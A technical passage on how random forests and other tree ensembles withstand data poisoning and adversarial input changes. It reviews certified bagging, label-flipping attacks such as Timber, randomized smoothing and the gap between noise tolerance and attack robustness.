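Suppose every tree in a forest has the leaf described earlier, and each tree draws its own resample from the poisoned data. On average, the leaf receives 19 positive labels for every 21 negative ones, but the numbers vary from tree to tree. The wrong class has the majority in about 59 per cent of the trees, so the forest is wrong too. If the poisoner flips 20 labels instead of 16, that share rises to about 93 per cent. Unlike random errors, the poisoner's errors make the trees wrong about the same inputs, so adding more trees makes the wrong answer more certain.

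Smaller resamples keep poisoned examples out of more trees. If each tree uses k draws from n training examples, the probability that it contains none of the r poisoned examples is about e^(−rk/n). With k equal to a hundredth of n, a tree has an 82 per cent chance of containing none of 20 poisoned examples, and most trees remain clean with up to 69. But each tree then has very little data to learn from, and even the much larger resamples in Sabzevari and colleagues' tests usually made forests less accurate when the labels were correct.

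### Certificates against poisoning

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turn this calculation into a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. A simple argument gives their result for attacks that modify existing examples. If r examples are poisoned, a resample of k draws contains at least one of them with probability

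c = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k.

In the worst case, every tree trained on a poisoned example switches from the right class to the strongest wrong one. The right class loses a share c of the votes and the wrong class gains as much, so the vote margin m drops by at most 2c. The prediction can't change if m is greater than 2c. The table shows how many poisoned examples this allows in a training set of 10,000.

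| Draws per tree | Unanimous vote (m = 1) | 80 to 20 vote (m = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 | 69 | 35 |

A standard resample gives no protection that this method can prove, even when all the trees agree.

The argument makes no assumption about how a tree learns from its resample, so it covers random forests as well as other models. For the same reason, its guarantees are very conservative. One wrong label among thousands often has no effect on a tree's answer for a particular input, so a prediction without a certificate may still be hard to change. Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger number of errors without assuming something about the learning algorithm.

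They tested the method on MNIST by training 1,000 neural networks, each on 100 draws from the 60,000 training images. The certified accuracy for 100 poisoned examples was 91.1 per cent, meaning that at least this share of the test images would be classified correctly however an attacker modified, deleted or inserted 100 training images. By the formula above, each of those predictions needs a vote margin of more than about 0.31. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images and 50 draws per network, the certified accuracy was 96.95 per cent for 50 poisoned examples. Larger resamples raised accuracy on clean data but made certified accuracy fall faster as the number of poisoned examples grew. Because the models were neural networks, these figures do not show how accurate a certified forest would be.

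Other methods directly limit how many models each example can affect. Jia and colleagues mention concurrent work by Levine and Feizi, who divide the training set into separate parts with a hash function, which computes a number from each example's contents. The example is assigned to a part based on that number. If each part trains one model, changing one label can change at most one vote. If 21 models vote unanimously, their prediction still wins by at least 11 to 10 after any 10 label flips.

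Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, propose hash bagging, which replaces random resampling with a hash-based choice of subsets and limits how far any one poisoned example can spread. They report that it improves robustness "almost for free" compared with ordinary bagging. They also compute how many predictions one poisoned training set can change at once. Certifying each prediction separately doesn't give this number, because the poisoned examples that would change one prediction may not affect another.

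### Forests with many random flips

In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, the attacker has little or no knowledge and picks the labels at random, so in effect the experiment measures tolerance of heavy random noise. The paper compares a single random forest with groups of up to 21 forests, each trained on a separate part of the data, which then vote among themselves. These are the results for a single forest and for 21:

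| Data set | Single forest: 0%, 10%, 35% flipped | 21 forests: 0%, 10%, 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules | 91.9%, 88.4%, 69.5% | 88.2%, 89.0%, 81.4% |
| Android malware | 98.8%, 96.5%, 76.3% | 97.1%, 97.2%, 96.2% |
| Spam | 94.9%, 91.7%, 77.5% | 90.1%, 90.5%, 90.2% |

Splitting the data helps a great deal when many labels are wrong. On the malware data, with more than a third of the labels flipped, it reduces the loss of accuracy from 22.6 percentage points to 0.9. It lowers accuracy when the labels are good, most clearly on the spam data, where 21 forests start almost five points lower. A smaller group of forests is often a reasonable compromise. On the malware data, three forests reached 98.5 per cent accuracy with clean labels and 98.1 per cent with a tenth of the labels flipped.

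The malware result also shows that noise tolerance can far exceed what can be guaranteed against an attacker. With 35 per cent of the 11,607 training labels flipped at random, or about 4,060 flips, 21 forests lose less than one point of accuracy. But the counting argument for 21 models guarantees even a unanimous prediction against only 10 chosen flips. This guarantee holds because the paper computes the hash from the features alone, so flipping a label doesn't move an example to another forest. Changing a unanimous prediction takes more than 10 flips, but the experiment with random flips can't show how many more.

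Errors in the measurements did not substantially reduce the single forest's accuracy. In the paper's tests, the attacker altered up to 35 per cent of the features in up to 35 per cent of the training examples, setting values to zero, moving them outside their valid range, or replacing them with values typical of the opposite class. Most of the features in each altered example were still correct, and the trees could split on those. But the attacker again picked the examples and features at random, so it remains unclear how much harm someone who chose them carefully could do.

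### Forests with chosen flips

In Timber, a white-box attack by Calzavara and colleagues, the attacker carefully chooses which labels to change. The attacker can change only labels, as someone with a rogue mailbox might do by reporting spam as legitimate mail.

An attacker cannot try every combination of labels, because there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick 10 labels from 1,000. A simpler method is to flip each label in turn, retrain the forest each time, keep the flip that lowers accuracy most, and repeat until reaching the limit on flips. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, attacking even a single tree this way means growing up to 2.5 million trees.

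Timber makes the same choices with less computation. For each node, it finds which labels it could flip without changing the best split. This is fast because the gain of a split depends only on how many examples of each class lie on either side. To test a flip, Timber follows the example down the tree to the first node where the best split might change and regrows the tree from there. On the spam data, this reduced the attack time from almost seven hours to just over three. A faster version, which accepts the first harmful flip it finds instead of searching for the most harmful one, took about 15 minutes.

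The table shows results with flips equal to 10 per cent of the training set. The F1 score combines the share of positive examples that the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Data set | Accuracy before and after | F1 before and after | F1 with relabelling | F1 with hash bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules | 0.96, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
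| Wine | 0.99, 0.86 | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spam | 0.94, 0.81 | 0.92, 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.96, 0.71 | 0.97, 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On the spam data, the forest lost 13 percentage points of accuracy under attack. When the other study flipped 10 per cent of the spam labels at random, its single forest lost about 3 points, and it did not lose 13 until between 30 and 35 per cent of the labels were flipped. The comparison is rough, because that study balanced the two classes and trained its forests differently. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips, but left them out of their results because random flipping performed poorly as an attack.

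The breast-cancer forest lost 25 points, whereas a tree with fixed splits could lose at most about 20 from errors in 10 per cent of the labels. Changes to the splits may explain the difference, but the measurement is not very precise because the data set has only 569 records.

The result on musk molecules is weaker evidence that choosing labels carefully does more harm, although it looks the most dramatic. The attack flips only positive labels, and only about 15 per cent of the molecules in this data set are musks, so a budget of 10 per cent of all labels is enough to flip about two thirds of the musk labels. Flipping that many musk labels at random would also give most musk leaves the wrong majority. The spam result is more informative because the same budget covers only about a quarter of the spam labels.

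The forests were also small, with 7 to 15 trees, and were grown without bootstrap resampling. Resampling would not have excluded the poisoned labels, since 10 per cent of the spam training set is about 370 labels and each standard resample would contain more than half of them. A larger forest might still respond somewhat differently.

Knowing the training process helped the attacker. On the musk data, the better of two attacks without this knowledge lowered F1 to 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Timber and 0.34 for its faster version. The faster version can occasionally do better because Timber always takes the flip that looks most damaging at that step, and these flips may not form the most damaging combination.

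Calzavara and colleagues tested two defences. The first replaces a training label when a large enough share of the example's nearest neighbours have the same different label. The second, hash bagging, trains 5 to 40 forests, each on 2.5 to 20 per cent of the data. On average, each defence recovered about 0.15 of F1 and left a loss of about 0.16. These results may overstate the protection, because the test used the settings that worked best for the defender and the attacker did not take the defence into account.

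Hash bagging restored the original score on the breast-cancer data. The classes are so easy to separate that a tree with a single split reaches an F1 of 0.95. A small sample is therefore enough to learn the task, which makes this the most favourable case for a defence based on small subsets.

All these attacks aim to lower a forest's overall accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues note that there has been little research on poisoning that makes a forest misclassify particular inputs while leaving its overall performance intact. A supplier who wants one batch of faulty bearings to pass would need this second kind of attack, and checking the forest's overall accuracy would not reveal it.

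### Proofs for single trees

A certificate can cover more poisoned examples if it takes into account how trees learn. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, do this for single trees with a tool called Antidote. They assume that an attacker may have added up to r examples to the training set, but nobody knows which ones. The prediction for an input is safe if removing any r or fewer examples before training would not change it.

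In their example, 13 points lie on a line, some white and some black, and a tree splits them once, at 10. Seven of the nine points on the left are white and two are black, so the tree classifies an input of 5 as white. If the attacker may have added as many as two points, there are 92 possible training sets to check, counting the original. Antidote works with ranges instead of building 92 trees. Whichever two points we remove, the split at 10 remains one of the best, and the share of white points on the left stays between 5/7 and 1. White has the majority throughout this range, so the prediction is safe.

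The same approach works on much larger problems. For one handwritten 7 from the data set of 1s and 7s, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that the answer would have been the same even if up to 192 of the roughly 13,000 training images (about 1.5 per cent) were malicious. Checking every possibility separately would have meant training about 10^432 trees.

That figure shows that some predictions of a tree can withstand substantial poisoning, probably because they depend on large nodes in which one class is far ahead. But it is for one image, so we can't infer from it how often such proofs succeed. Antidote can also fail to find a proof for a safe prediction, because its ranges include combinations that no real training set would produce.

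## Random and chosen changes to the same input

After a random forest is trained, either random noise or an attacker can change the same input, so the two kinds of change can be compared directly.

Suppose a forest of 101 trees classifies a malicious file described by 20 numerical features. Of these trees, 65 vote "malicious" and 36 vote "benign", so the forest gets the file wrong only if at least 15 of the 65 switch. Suppose also that three of the features each control a separate group of seven of the 65 trees. Each group switches to "benign" when its feature rises past a threshold σ above the file's original value, and no other vote ever changes. Real forests are less regular, but their trees do tend to split on the same few informative features.

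Let random noise add an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to every feature. It pushes a feature past its threshold with a probability of 15.9 per cent, which gives these outcomes:

| Thresholds crossed | Probability | Votes for "malicious" and "benign" | Forest's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 65, 36 | malicious |
| 1 | 33.7% | 58, 43 | malicious |
| 2 | 6.4% | 51, 50 | malicious |
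| 3 | 0.4% | 44, 57 | benign |

Random noise changes some votes in 40 per cent of cases, but it changes the forest's answer in only about one case in 250. An attacker who knows the thresholds can change the answer every time by raising the three features by slightly more than σ each and leaving the other 17 alone.

The attack is also a smaller change than the noise, with an L2 length of √3 × σ, or 1.7σ, compared with a typical length of √20 × σ, or 4.5σ. Noise weakened to a typical length of 1.7σ crosses all three thresholds only about once in eight million tries. The attack therefore succeeds almost entirely because of its direction, not its length.

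Comparing the lengths of the noise and the attack can mislead, because most of the noise goes into features that have no effect. If the file had 784 features instead of 20 and the extra ones did nothing, the typical noise would be 28σ long, but the forest's error rate and the attack would stay the same. The comparison also depends on the measure. In L-infinity, which counts only the largest change to any feature, the attack has size σ and the noise on 20 features is typically about 2.1σ, so none of the attacker's three changes would look unusual on its own.

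### More thresholds to cross

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If m features must all cross thresholds that lie t standard deviations away, independent noise succeeds with probability Φ(−t)^m, while the attacker needs an L2 length of t√m × σ. With t = 1, as in the example, this gives:

| Features that must cross | Noise succeeds | Attacker's L2 length |
|---|---|---|
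| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.0σ |
| 3 | 1 in 250 | 1.7σ |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.2σ |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 3.2σ |

Going from three features to ten makes random failures about 400,000 times rarer but less than doubles the size of the change an attacker needs to make. A forest could therefore pass any practical test with random noise even though a chosen change of only 3.2σ would produce a wrong answer.

The probability falls this fast only if no other combination of features can produce the wrong answer. Suppose nine features, not three, each controlled seven of the 65 votes. Any three of them would then be enough, and noise would push at least three past their thresholds in 16 per cent of cases. The attacker would still need a change of 1.7σ, because that figure depends only on the smallest change that gives a wrong answer, while the noise error rate depends on all such changes.

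The errors also have to be independent. If one disturbance raises all three features by the same amount, they all cross their thresholds together, and the forest fails in 15.9 per cent of cases instead of the 0.4 per cent expected with independent errors.

*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* compares robustness to random and chosen changes on a forest of ten trees, each with at most three levels, using two classes of Iris flowers. For each test flower, the experiment used 10,000 noisy copies to estimate how often the answer changed, and searched for the nearest input with a different answer. The two measures ranked the flowers somewhat differently. Many flowers kept the same answer in nearly all their noisy copies, although their distances to a different answer varied. This is because once an input is well away from a threshold,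 moving it further away barely changes the chance that noise will push it across. Allowing the errors in the four measurements to be correlated also changed the estimates of robustness to noise.

Schweimer and Scher point out that computing noise robustness for each tree and averaging the results gives false answers, because it ignores how the trees depend on each other. In the original example of 101 trees, 21 trees each change their vote with a probability of 15.9 per cent. If all 21 depended on a single feature, each tree's probability would stay the same, but the forest would fail 40 times as often, and the attacker would need a change of only 1.0σ.

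Schweimer and Scher therefore add up the noise probability over the boxes of the whole forest. The number of boxes is the product, over all features, of the number of thresholds plus one, and it grows very quickly. They tested the method on a forest of five trees with at most three levels, using images of digits reduced to 25 pixels. For each of ten test images, the forest gave the same prediction in between 5,736 and 48,128 boxes as it did for the image itself, and adding up their probabilities took from two and a half to fifteen minutes. Leaving out boxes that the noise almost never reaches cut this to between 1 and 99 seconds, with an error of at most one percentage point. The method is still impractical for large forests with many features.

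### Why random noise has to be so much longer

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that to change the answer of such a classifier with d features, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest change that would do so.

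Square images that each contain one vertical or one horizontal line illustrate the difference between accuracy and robustness. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that just adds up the pixel values gets every image right without using the direction of the line.

Suppose the images have 784 pixels and a is 0.001. An attacker who lowers every pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than 0.001 changes the answer. All the changes have the same sign, so the sum drops by about 0.784, although the L2 length of the attack is only about 0.028. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per pixel has about the same typical length, but its positive and negative errors largely cancel, so the sum typically moves by only 0.028. The noise must be 28 (√784) times stronger to typically move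 the sum as far as the attack does.

Geometry explains the same result. The boundary of a linear classifier is a plane (a hyperplane in more than three dimensions), and an attacker moves the input straight towards it. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a random change is almost parallel to the boundary, so only about 1/√d of its length moves the input towards or away from it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend the result to classifiers with gently curved boundaries. They also consider a mixture of noise and attack, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the classification but can use only k randomly chosen directions. For an input with d dimensions, this change must be about √(d/k) times longer than in an unrestricted attack. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a change about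 ten times longer, which may still be too small to see in a picture. In tests on four neural networks, where the attacker controlled between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average length was within 10 per cent of this prediction.

### Corners instead of planes

A forest's boundary is not gently curved. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature at a point on the boundary by the radius of the largest ball that fits on one side and touches the boundary there, so a large radius means a nearly flat boundary. Their theorem for random noise requires a radius of at least 5d times the distance from the input to the boundary, where d is the number of features. For 784 features, that is almost 4,000 times the distance.

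The three thresholds that matter in the forest of 101 trees divide the space into eight boxes. The forest classifies inputs as benign in only one of them, where all three features are past their thresholds. The corner of this box is its nearest point to the file. No ball inside the box, however small, can touch the corner, so the boundary's curvature is infinite at the point where the attacker would aim. The 2016 theorem allows sharp corners where the boundaries between different pairs of classes meet, but that exception does not apply here because this corner lies between just two classes.

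The √d rule fails for this forest. A straight line drawn through the file in a random direction reaches the "benign" box only if all three features rise together towards one of its ends. Only a quarter of lines do this, and along the rest no change of any length alters the answer. Very strong Gaussian noise would push a linear classifier's error rate on this input towards 50 per cent, but this forest's error rate never exceeds one in eight, because the noise must raise all three features to change the answer and each is as likely to fall as to rise.

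Limiting which features an attacker can change also affects the forest differently from a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker can change only ten of the 20 features, picked at random. Against a linear classifier with equal weights, the shortest attack becomes √2 times longer. Against the forest, an attack is possible only if the ten include all three features that matter, which happens in 10.5 per cent of cases. Restricting access may therefore protect a forest better than the linear theory suggests, provided the restriction covers the features on which many trees depend.

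Half of the linear result still holds when all the wrong answers lie in one box. The gap between noise and attack is then at least as large as for a linear classifier at the same distance, and often far larger. The shortest line from the input to the box meets it at a point, and the plane through that point at right angles to the line has the whole box on its far side, because boxes are convex. Noise therefore lands in the box no more often than it lands beyond the plane. For a plane at 1.7σ, the probability is 4.2 per cent for the plane and 0.4 per cent for the forest's box. With ten features, it is 0.08 per cent for the plane and one in 100 million for the box.

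Many boxes together can narrow the gap between the length of noise and the length of an attack needed to cause an error. Take an input with 784 features, each with a threshold at distance r, and suppose that crossing any one of them changes the answer. Noise then causes errors 16 per cent of the time when its typical length is about 8r, while a linear classifier at the same distance would need noise of length 28r to reach that rate. This is about the worst case for noise tolerance with single thresholds, and the noise must still be about eight times as long as the attack.

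### How close an error must be

It would be wrong to conclude that noise tells us nothing about attacks. If Gaussian noise causes errors at a known rate, this limits how far away those errors can be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the linear case, where an error rate μ below one half determines the distance to the nearest error exactly:

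distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative for μ below one half. An error rate of 1 per cent gives a distance of 2.3σ. In 784 dimensions, the noise that produced this error rate has a typical length of 28σ, so the nearest error is twelve times closer to the input than a typical noisy copy is.

For other classifiers, the formula becomes an upper limit. If noise around an input causes errors at rate μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Ford and colleagues derive this from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. By this theorem, among all regions that the noise hits with a given probability, the region on one side of a plane has the fewest noisy copies near it. Any other shape, including a set of boxes, is at least as close to the typical copy. The limit therefore applies to any classifier, including a forest. In the example, an error rate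 of 0.4 per cent gives a limit of 2.65σ, and the median distance from a noisy copy of the file to the "benign" box is about 2.2σ.

However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies, and the original input may be much farther from an error. For example, a classifier in 784 dimensions might be right about every point within 29.6σ of the original input and wrong about every point beyond that. Noise would then cause an error about 1 per cent of the time. A typical noisy copy, 28σ from the original input, would be less than 2σ from an error, but an attacker starting from the original input would have to move it 29.6σ.

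If all the errors lie in one box, the argument with the plane shows that the original input is within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The file is 1.7σ away, within the limit of 2.65σ. If the errors lie in K boxes, the noise must hit at least one of them with a probability of μ/K or more, so the nearest error is within −σΦ⁻¹(μ/K). For an error rate of 1 per cent and a million boxes, that is 5.6σ, only a fifth of the length of the noise in 784 dimensions. A large forest can have so many boxes that the limit is useless.

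A low error rate under noise is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For the typical noisy copy to be at least 5σ from any error, the error rate must be below about one in 3.5 million. Finding no errors in 10,000 noisy copies is far too small a test to establish a rate that low.

Noise can also reduce a forest's resistance to attack while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose the attacker's limit in the example is 1.7σ, just short of the √3 × σ needed to attack the original file. The forest still classifies 99.6 per cent of the noisy copies correctly, but about 29 per cent of the copies are within the attacker's reach. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) reports a similar result from real data. It compares the accuracy and adversarial robustness of tree-based classifiers over 100 synthetic test sets close to the original one, and finds that robustness is generally more sensitive than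 accuracy to small amounts of noise. The paper concludes that measuring robustness on a single test set can give a false sense of security.

### When one kind of robustness improves the other

In neural networks, the two kinds of robustness often improve together. Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest error around each test image in networks that classify photographs. The distances were close to what the linear formula predicts from the error rate in noise. Training on noisy images made the networks more tolerant of noise and moved the nearest errors somewhat further away. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from crafted inputs, also did both, but had a larger effect on the distance.

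Because of this link, testing with random noise is an easy way to check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for image classifiers, including one that compresses each picture before the network sees it. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made errors harder to find. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this test would have been an early warning.

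The exception they report, a network for MNIST digits, is more relevant to forests than the rule. After adversarial training against small L-infinity changes, the network classified 98.4 per cent of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.2 per cent for an ordinary network. In Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for the ordinary network. When random pixels turned black or white instead, its accuracy was 27.5 per cent and the ordinary network's was 81.4 per cent.

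Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to compare pixels with a threshold, much as a tree does. Most pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1, so with a threshold of 0.5, changing every pixel by 0.3 has almost no effect. But Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves about 5 per cent of pixels by more than 0.5 in the harmful direction, which turns some 37 pixels of a 784-pixel image fully from black to white or from white to black. A model that depends on thresholds, as forests do throughout, can therefore resist small changes to every feature and still poorly tolerate noise that contains a few large changes.

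### Turning noise tolerance into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses noise deliberately to build a new classifier from an existing one. To classify an input, it adds random noise many times, runs the original classifier on all the noisy copies and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian and the original classifier gives this answer on a share p of the copies, with p above one half, then no change with an L2 length below

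R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new classifier's answer. With p at 90 per cent the radius R is 1.3σ, and with p at 99 per cent it is 2.3σ.

Changing the input by a length of s shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. The share p of copies with the right answer drops fastest if, as before, those copies all lie on one side of a plane and the shift goes straight across it. Even then, the share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which is above one half as long as s is less than R. With several classes, using the runner-up's share can improve the guarantee. *Position* (2025) gives the radius as (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ is the top share and p₂ is the runner-up's. With shares of 70 and 20 per cent, the radius is 0.68σ instead of 0.52σ.

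The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original. In the example, the original forest classifies 99.6 per cent of the noisy copies of the file correctly, so the smoothed forest has a certified radius of 2.65σ, but a change of 1.7σ is enough to make the original forest misclassify the file. After that change, each of the three features is barely past its threshold, and fresh noise pushes each one back about half of the time. Only one noisy copy in eight is past all three thresholds, so the smoothed forest still classifies the file as malicious by a wide majority. To fool the smoothed forest, the attacker has to raise each feature by 1.8σ, a change with a total length of 3.15σ.

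Noise tolerance does give resistance to attack here, but the smoothed forest misclassifies some other inputs. For example, the original forest correctly classifies a harmless file as benign when its three features each lie half a standard deviation of the noise above their thresholds. Noise pushes at least one of these features below its threshold in two thirds of the noisy copies, so the smoothed forest classifies the file as malicious. In general, smoothing removes small regions and sharp corners from the decision boundary, whether or not they classified inputs correctly.

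Randomized smoothing is also slow. For most classifiers nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit from random samples, typically 100,000 for each input. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ at the usual confidence of 99.9 per cent, even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

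### Smoothing ensembles of one-split trees

For very simple trees, p can be computed exactly. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) does this for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump uses only one feature, so the method first groups the stumps by feature. If the noise on different features is independent, the groups' combined outputs are independent too, and an algorithm can add in one group at a time, just as one would calculate the probabilities for the total of several dice. For the 101 trees, this procedure gives the 59.5, 33.7, 6.4 and 0.4 per cent in the table of outcomes.

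The calculation took about 1.2 seconds on the task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s, with about 2,000 images and more than 500 stumps. The resulting certificates hold with certainty, whereas sampling leaves a small probability of error. Horváth and colleagues compared their results with those of Wang and colleagues' earlier method, which certifies an unsmoothed ensemble by estimating the worst case. Certified accuracy here covers every change to the input within the stated L2 radius.

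| Task | L2 radius | Earlier method: accuracy, certified accuracy | Smoothed stumps: accuracy, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 91.2%, 60.6% | 100%, 82.5% |
| Pictures of shoes | 0.4 | 75.5%, 51.5% | 91.0%, 84.5% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.8 | 95.6%, 63.4% | 99.2%, 96.3% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.8 | 86.3%, 23.0% | 96.3%, 89.6% |

An attacker limited to an L2 length of 0.8 can change one pixel by 0.8 or all 784 pixels by about 0.03 each. The earlier method's figure of 23.0 per cent may be low partly because its guarantee is hard to prove.

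The improvement didn't come from smoothing alone, because Horváth and colleagues also trained the stumps for noise. They chose each split and each leaf's prediction to suit the whole distribution of noisy copies, and the results in the table also use boosting aimed at the certificates. On the breast-cancer data, with a noise level of σ = 1, they compared three ways of training without that extra step:

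| Training | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the exact noise distribution | 100% | 86.1% | 30.7% |
| On random noisy copies | 99.3% | 75.2% | 8.8% |
| On clean data | 26.3% | 25.5% | 25.5% |

When smoothing added noise to their inputs, the accuracy of the stumps trained on clean data fell to 26.3 per cent at radius zero, far below what guessing the more common class would achieve. An ordinary ensemble may tolerate everyday measurement noise and still be useless for smoothing, which requires noise about as large as the attacks it is meant to stop.

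Other kinds of noise give guarantees for other measures of the size of a change. Uniform noise between −λ and λ on each feature gives a guaranteed L1 radius of 2λ(p − ½). When Horváth and colleagues made this noise very strong, training placed some thresholds outside the range of the original data, where only noisy copies can cross them. With this noise, certified accuracy on the digits 1 and 5 was 87.3 per cent at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 83.8 per cent at a radius of 1 for the earlier method.

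Adding Gaussian noise to non-numerical features, such as a person's occupation, makes no sense, so Horváth and colleagues treat them separately. They compute the worst effect that changing a limited number of these features could have and subtract it before calculating the radius. On credit records, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 74.1 per cent without an attack. It fell to 67.3 per cent against changes of up to 0.5 to the numerical features, and to 52.7 per cent against a change to a single non-numerical feature.

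Horváth and colleagues say that their method extends to single decision trees but not to arbitrary ensembles of them. Each tree in a random forest usually splits on several features, and different trees share some of these, so the trees can no longer be grouped by feature into independent parts. They think this limitation matters little in practice, because earlier work found ensembles of deeper trees much more sensitive to attack than ensembles of stumps. That is a good argument for choosing stumps when building a new model, but it helps less when the task needs deeper trees, since a sum of stumps cannot represent a rule in which the effect of one feature reverses depending on another. Sampling can still be used with an existing forest, because randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but the forest must then give the right answer on most copies under strong noise, and ordinary training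 does not prepare it for that.

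## How the forest's design leaves room for an attacker

Ordinary training aims for accuracy on data like the training data. It never measures how much an input must change before the forest gives a different answer. Several of the design choices that help the forest tolerate random errors also make it easier for an attacker to cause wrong answers.

### Splits that ignore distance

Gini impurity depends only on how many examples of each class fall on each side of a threshold. This protects training against outliers, because a reading of 900 counts the same as a reading of 0.9 if both are above the threshold. But it also means a wide gap between the classes does not improve a split's score.

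Suppose a node holds 100 examples, 50 from each class, with features on a scale from 0 to 1. Feature A separates the classes perfectly, but with a gap of only 0.02. Feature B has a gap of 0.5 but leaves one example on the wrong side. The split on A has a gain of 0.50. The split on B puts 51 examples on one side, one of them from the other class, which gives that side an impurity of 2 × 50/51 × 1/51 = 0.038. The other side is pure, so the weighted average impurity is 0.02 and the gain is 0.48.

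The algorithm therefore splits on A. It usually places the threshold in the middle of the gap, so a change of just over 0.01 can move the nearest examples across it. A split on B would require a change of just over 0.25.

If the values in each class are spread evenly over the rest of the scale, the two splits have these error rates:

| Change to the chosen feature | Split on A | Split on B |
|---|---|---|
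| None | 0% | 1% |
| Random, evenly spread between −0.1 and +0.1 | 4% | 1% |
| Chosen, up to 0.1 | 18% | 1% |

Here the narrow gap makes the tree somewhat worse under random noise and much worse under attack. Random errors of up to 0.1 in the training measurements would have helped, because the classes would have overlapped on A, A's gain would have dropped to about 0.42, and the algorithm would have chosen B. Errors of up to 0.02 would have been too small to change the choice. Training methods that take distance into account can choose B even when the data are clean.

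### Features that many trees share

The same narrow gap can affect many trees at once. In bagging, every tree can split on any feature. About 63 per cent of the resamples contain the example that B misplaces, and in all of these A is the better feature, so most trees split on A at the root. Their thresholds differ slightly because some resamples lack the examples nearest to the gap. Even so, for an input at the edge of the gap, a change of about 0.02 in A is enough to change the majority vote.

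A random forest limits this by making only a random subset of the features available at each node. With 4 of 20 features available, only a fifth of the trees can use A at the root. If the other trees never used A, changing it would reduce the margin of a unanimous vote from 1 to 0.6, and the forest would still be right. The random subsets also help against noise, because an error in one measurement affects fewer votes.

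But a tree that misses feature A at the root can still split on it at a later node. If each node's random subset has a 20 per cent chance of including A, the probability that A is available at least once along a path of five nodes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Data sets also often contain several measurements of much the same thing. A subset that leaves out a bearing's peak vibration may still include its average vibration, and an attacker who damps the bearing lowers both.

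Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, give some idea of how much the feature subsets help. On a simulated task with five features, they divided each ensemble into groups of trees and measured the correlation between the groups' errors. It averaged 0.92 for bagging, 0.81 for a random forest and 0.49 for AdaBoost. The subsets may account for only part of the difference between bagging and the forest, because the bagging groups were larger than the forest's groups of 20 trees, and larger groups are more alike. The task's 20 per cent label noise probably raised all three figures, since no group could predict the wrong labels.

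### Sudden changes at thresholds

Small errors that cross no threshold have no effect on a tree. A broken sensor that reports an extremely high value can do no more harm than one that reads just above the tree's highest threshold for that feature.

The thresholds in a forest's trees also help an attacker. To fool a linear classifier, he has to shift the weighted sum to the decision boundary, and each change to a feature contributes in proportion to its size. In a tree, a change matters only if it crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, raising a reading from 0.59 to 0.61 can have the same effect as raising it to 0.99. Different trees also tend to have similar thresholds because they compute them from overlapping sets of training values, so a small change can shift a large part of the vote.

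Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, study an odd result of these jumps. A glitch is a narrow range of one feature in which the model's output moves sharply one way and then back while the other features stay the same. Their example is a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They found a glitch in a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. More concave points on the cell boundaries usually mean a higher likelihood of cancer, but as their number rose, the predicted likelihood dropped abruptly and then jumped back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

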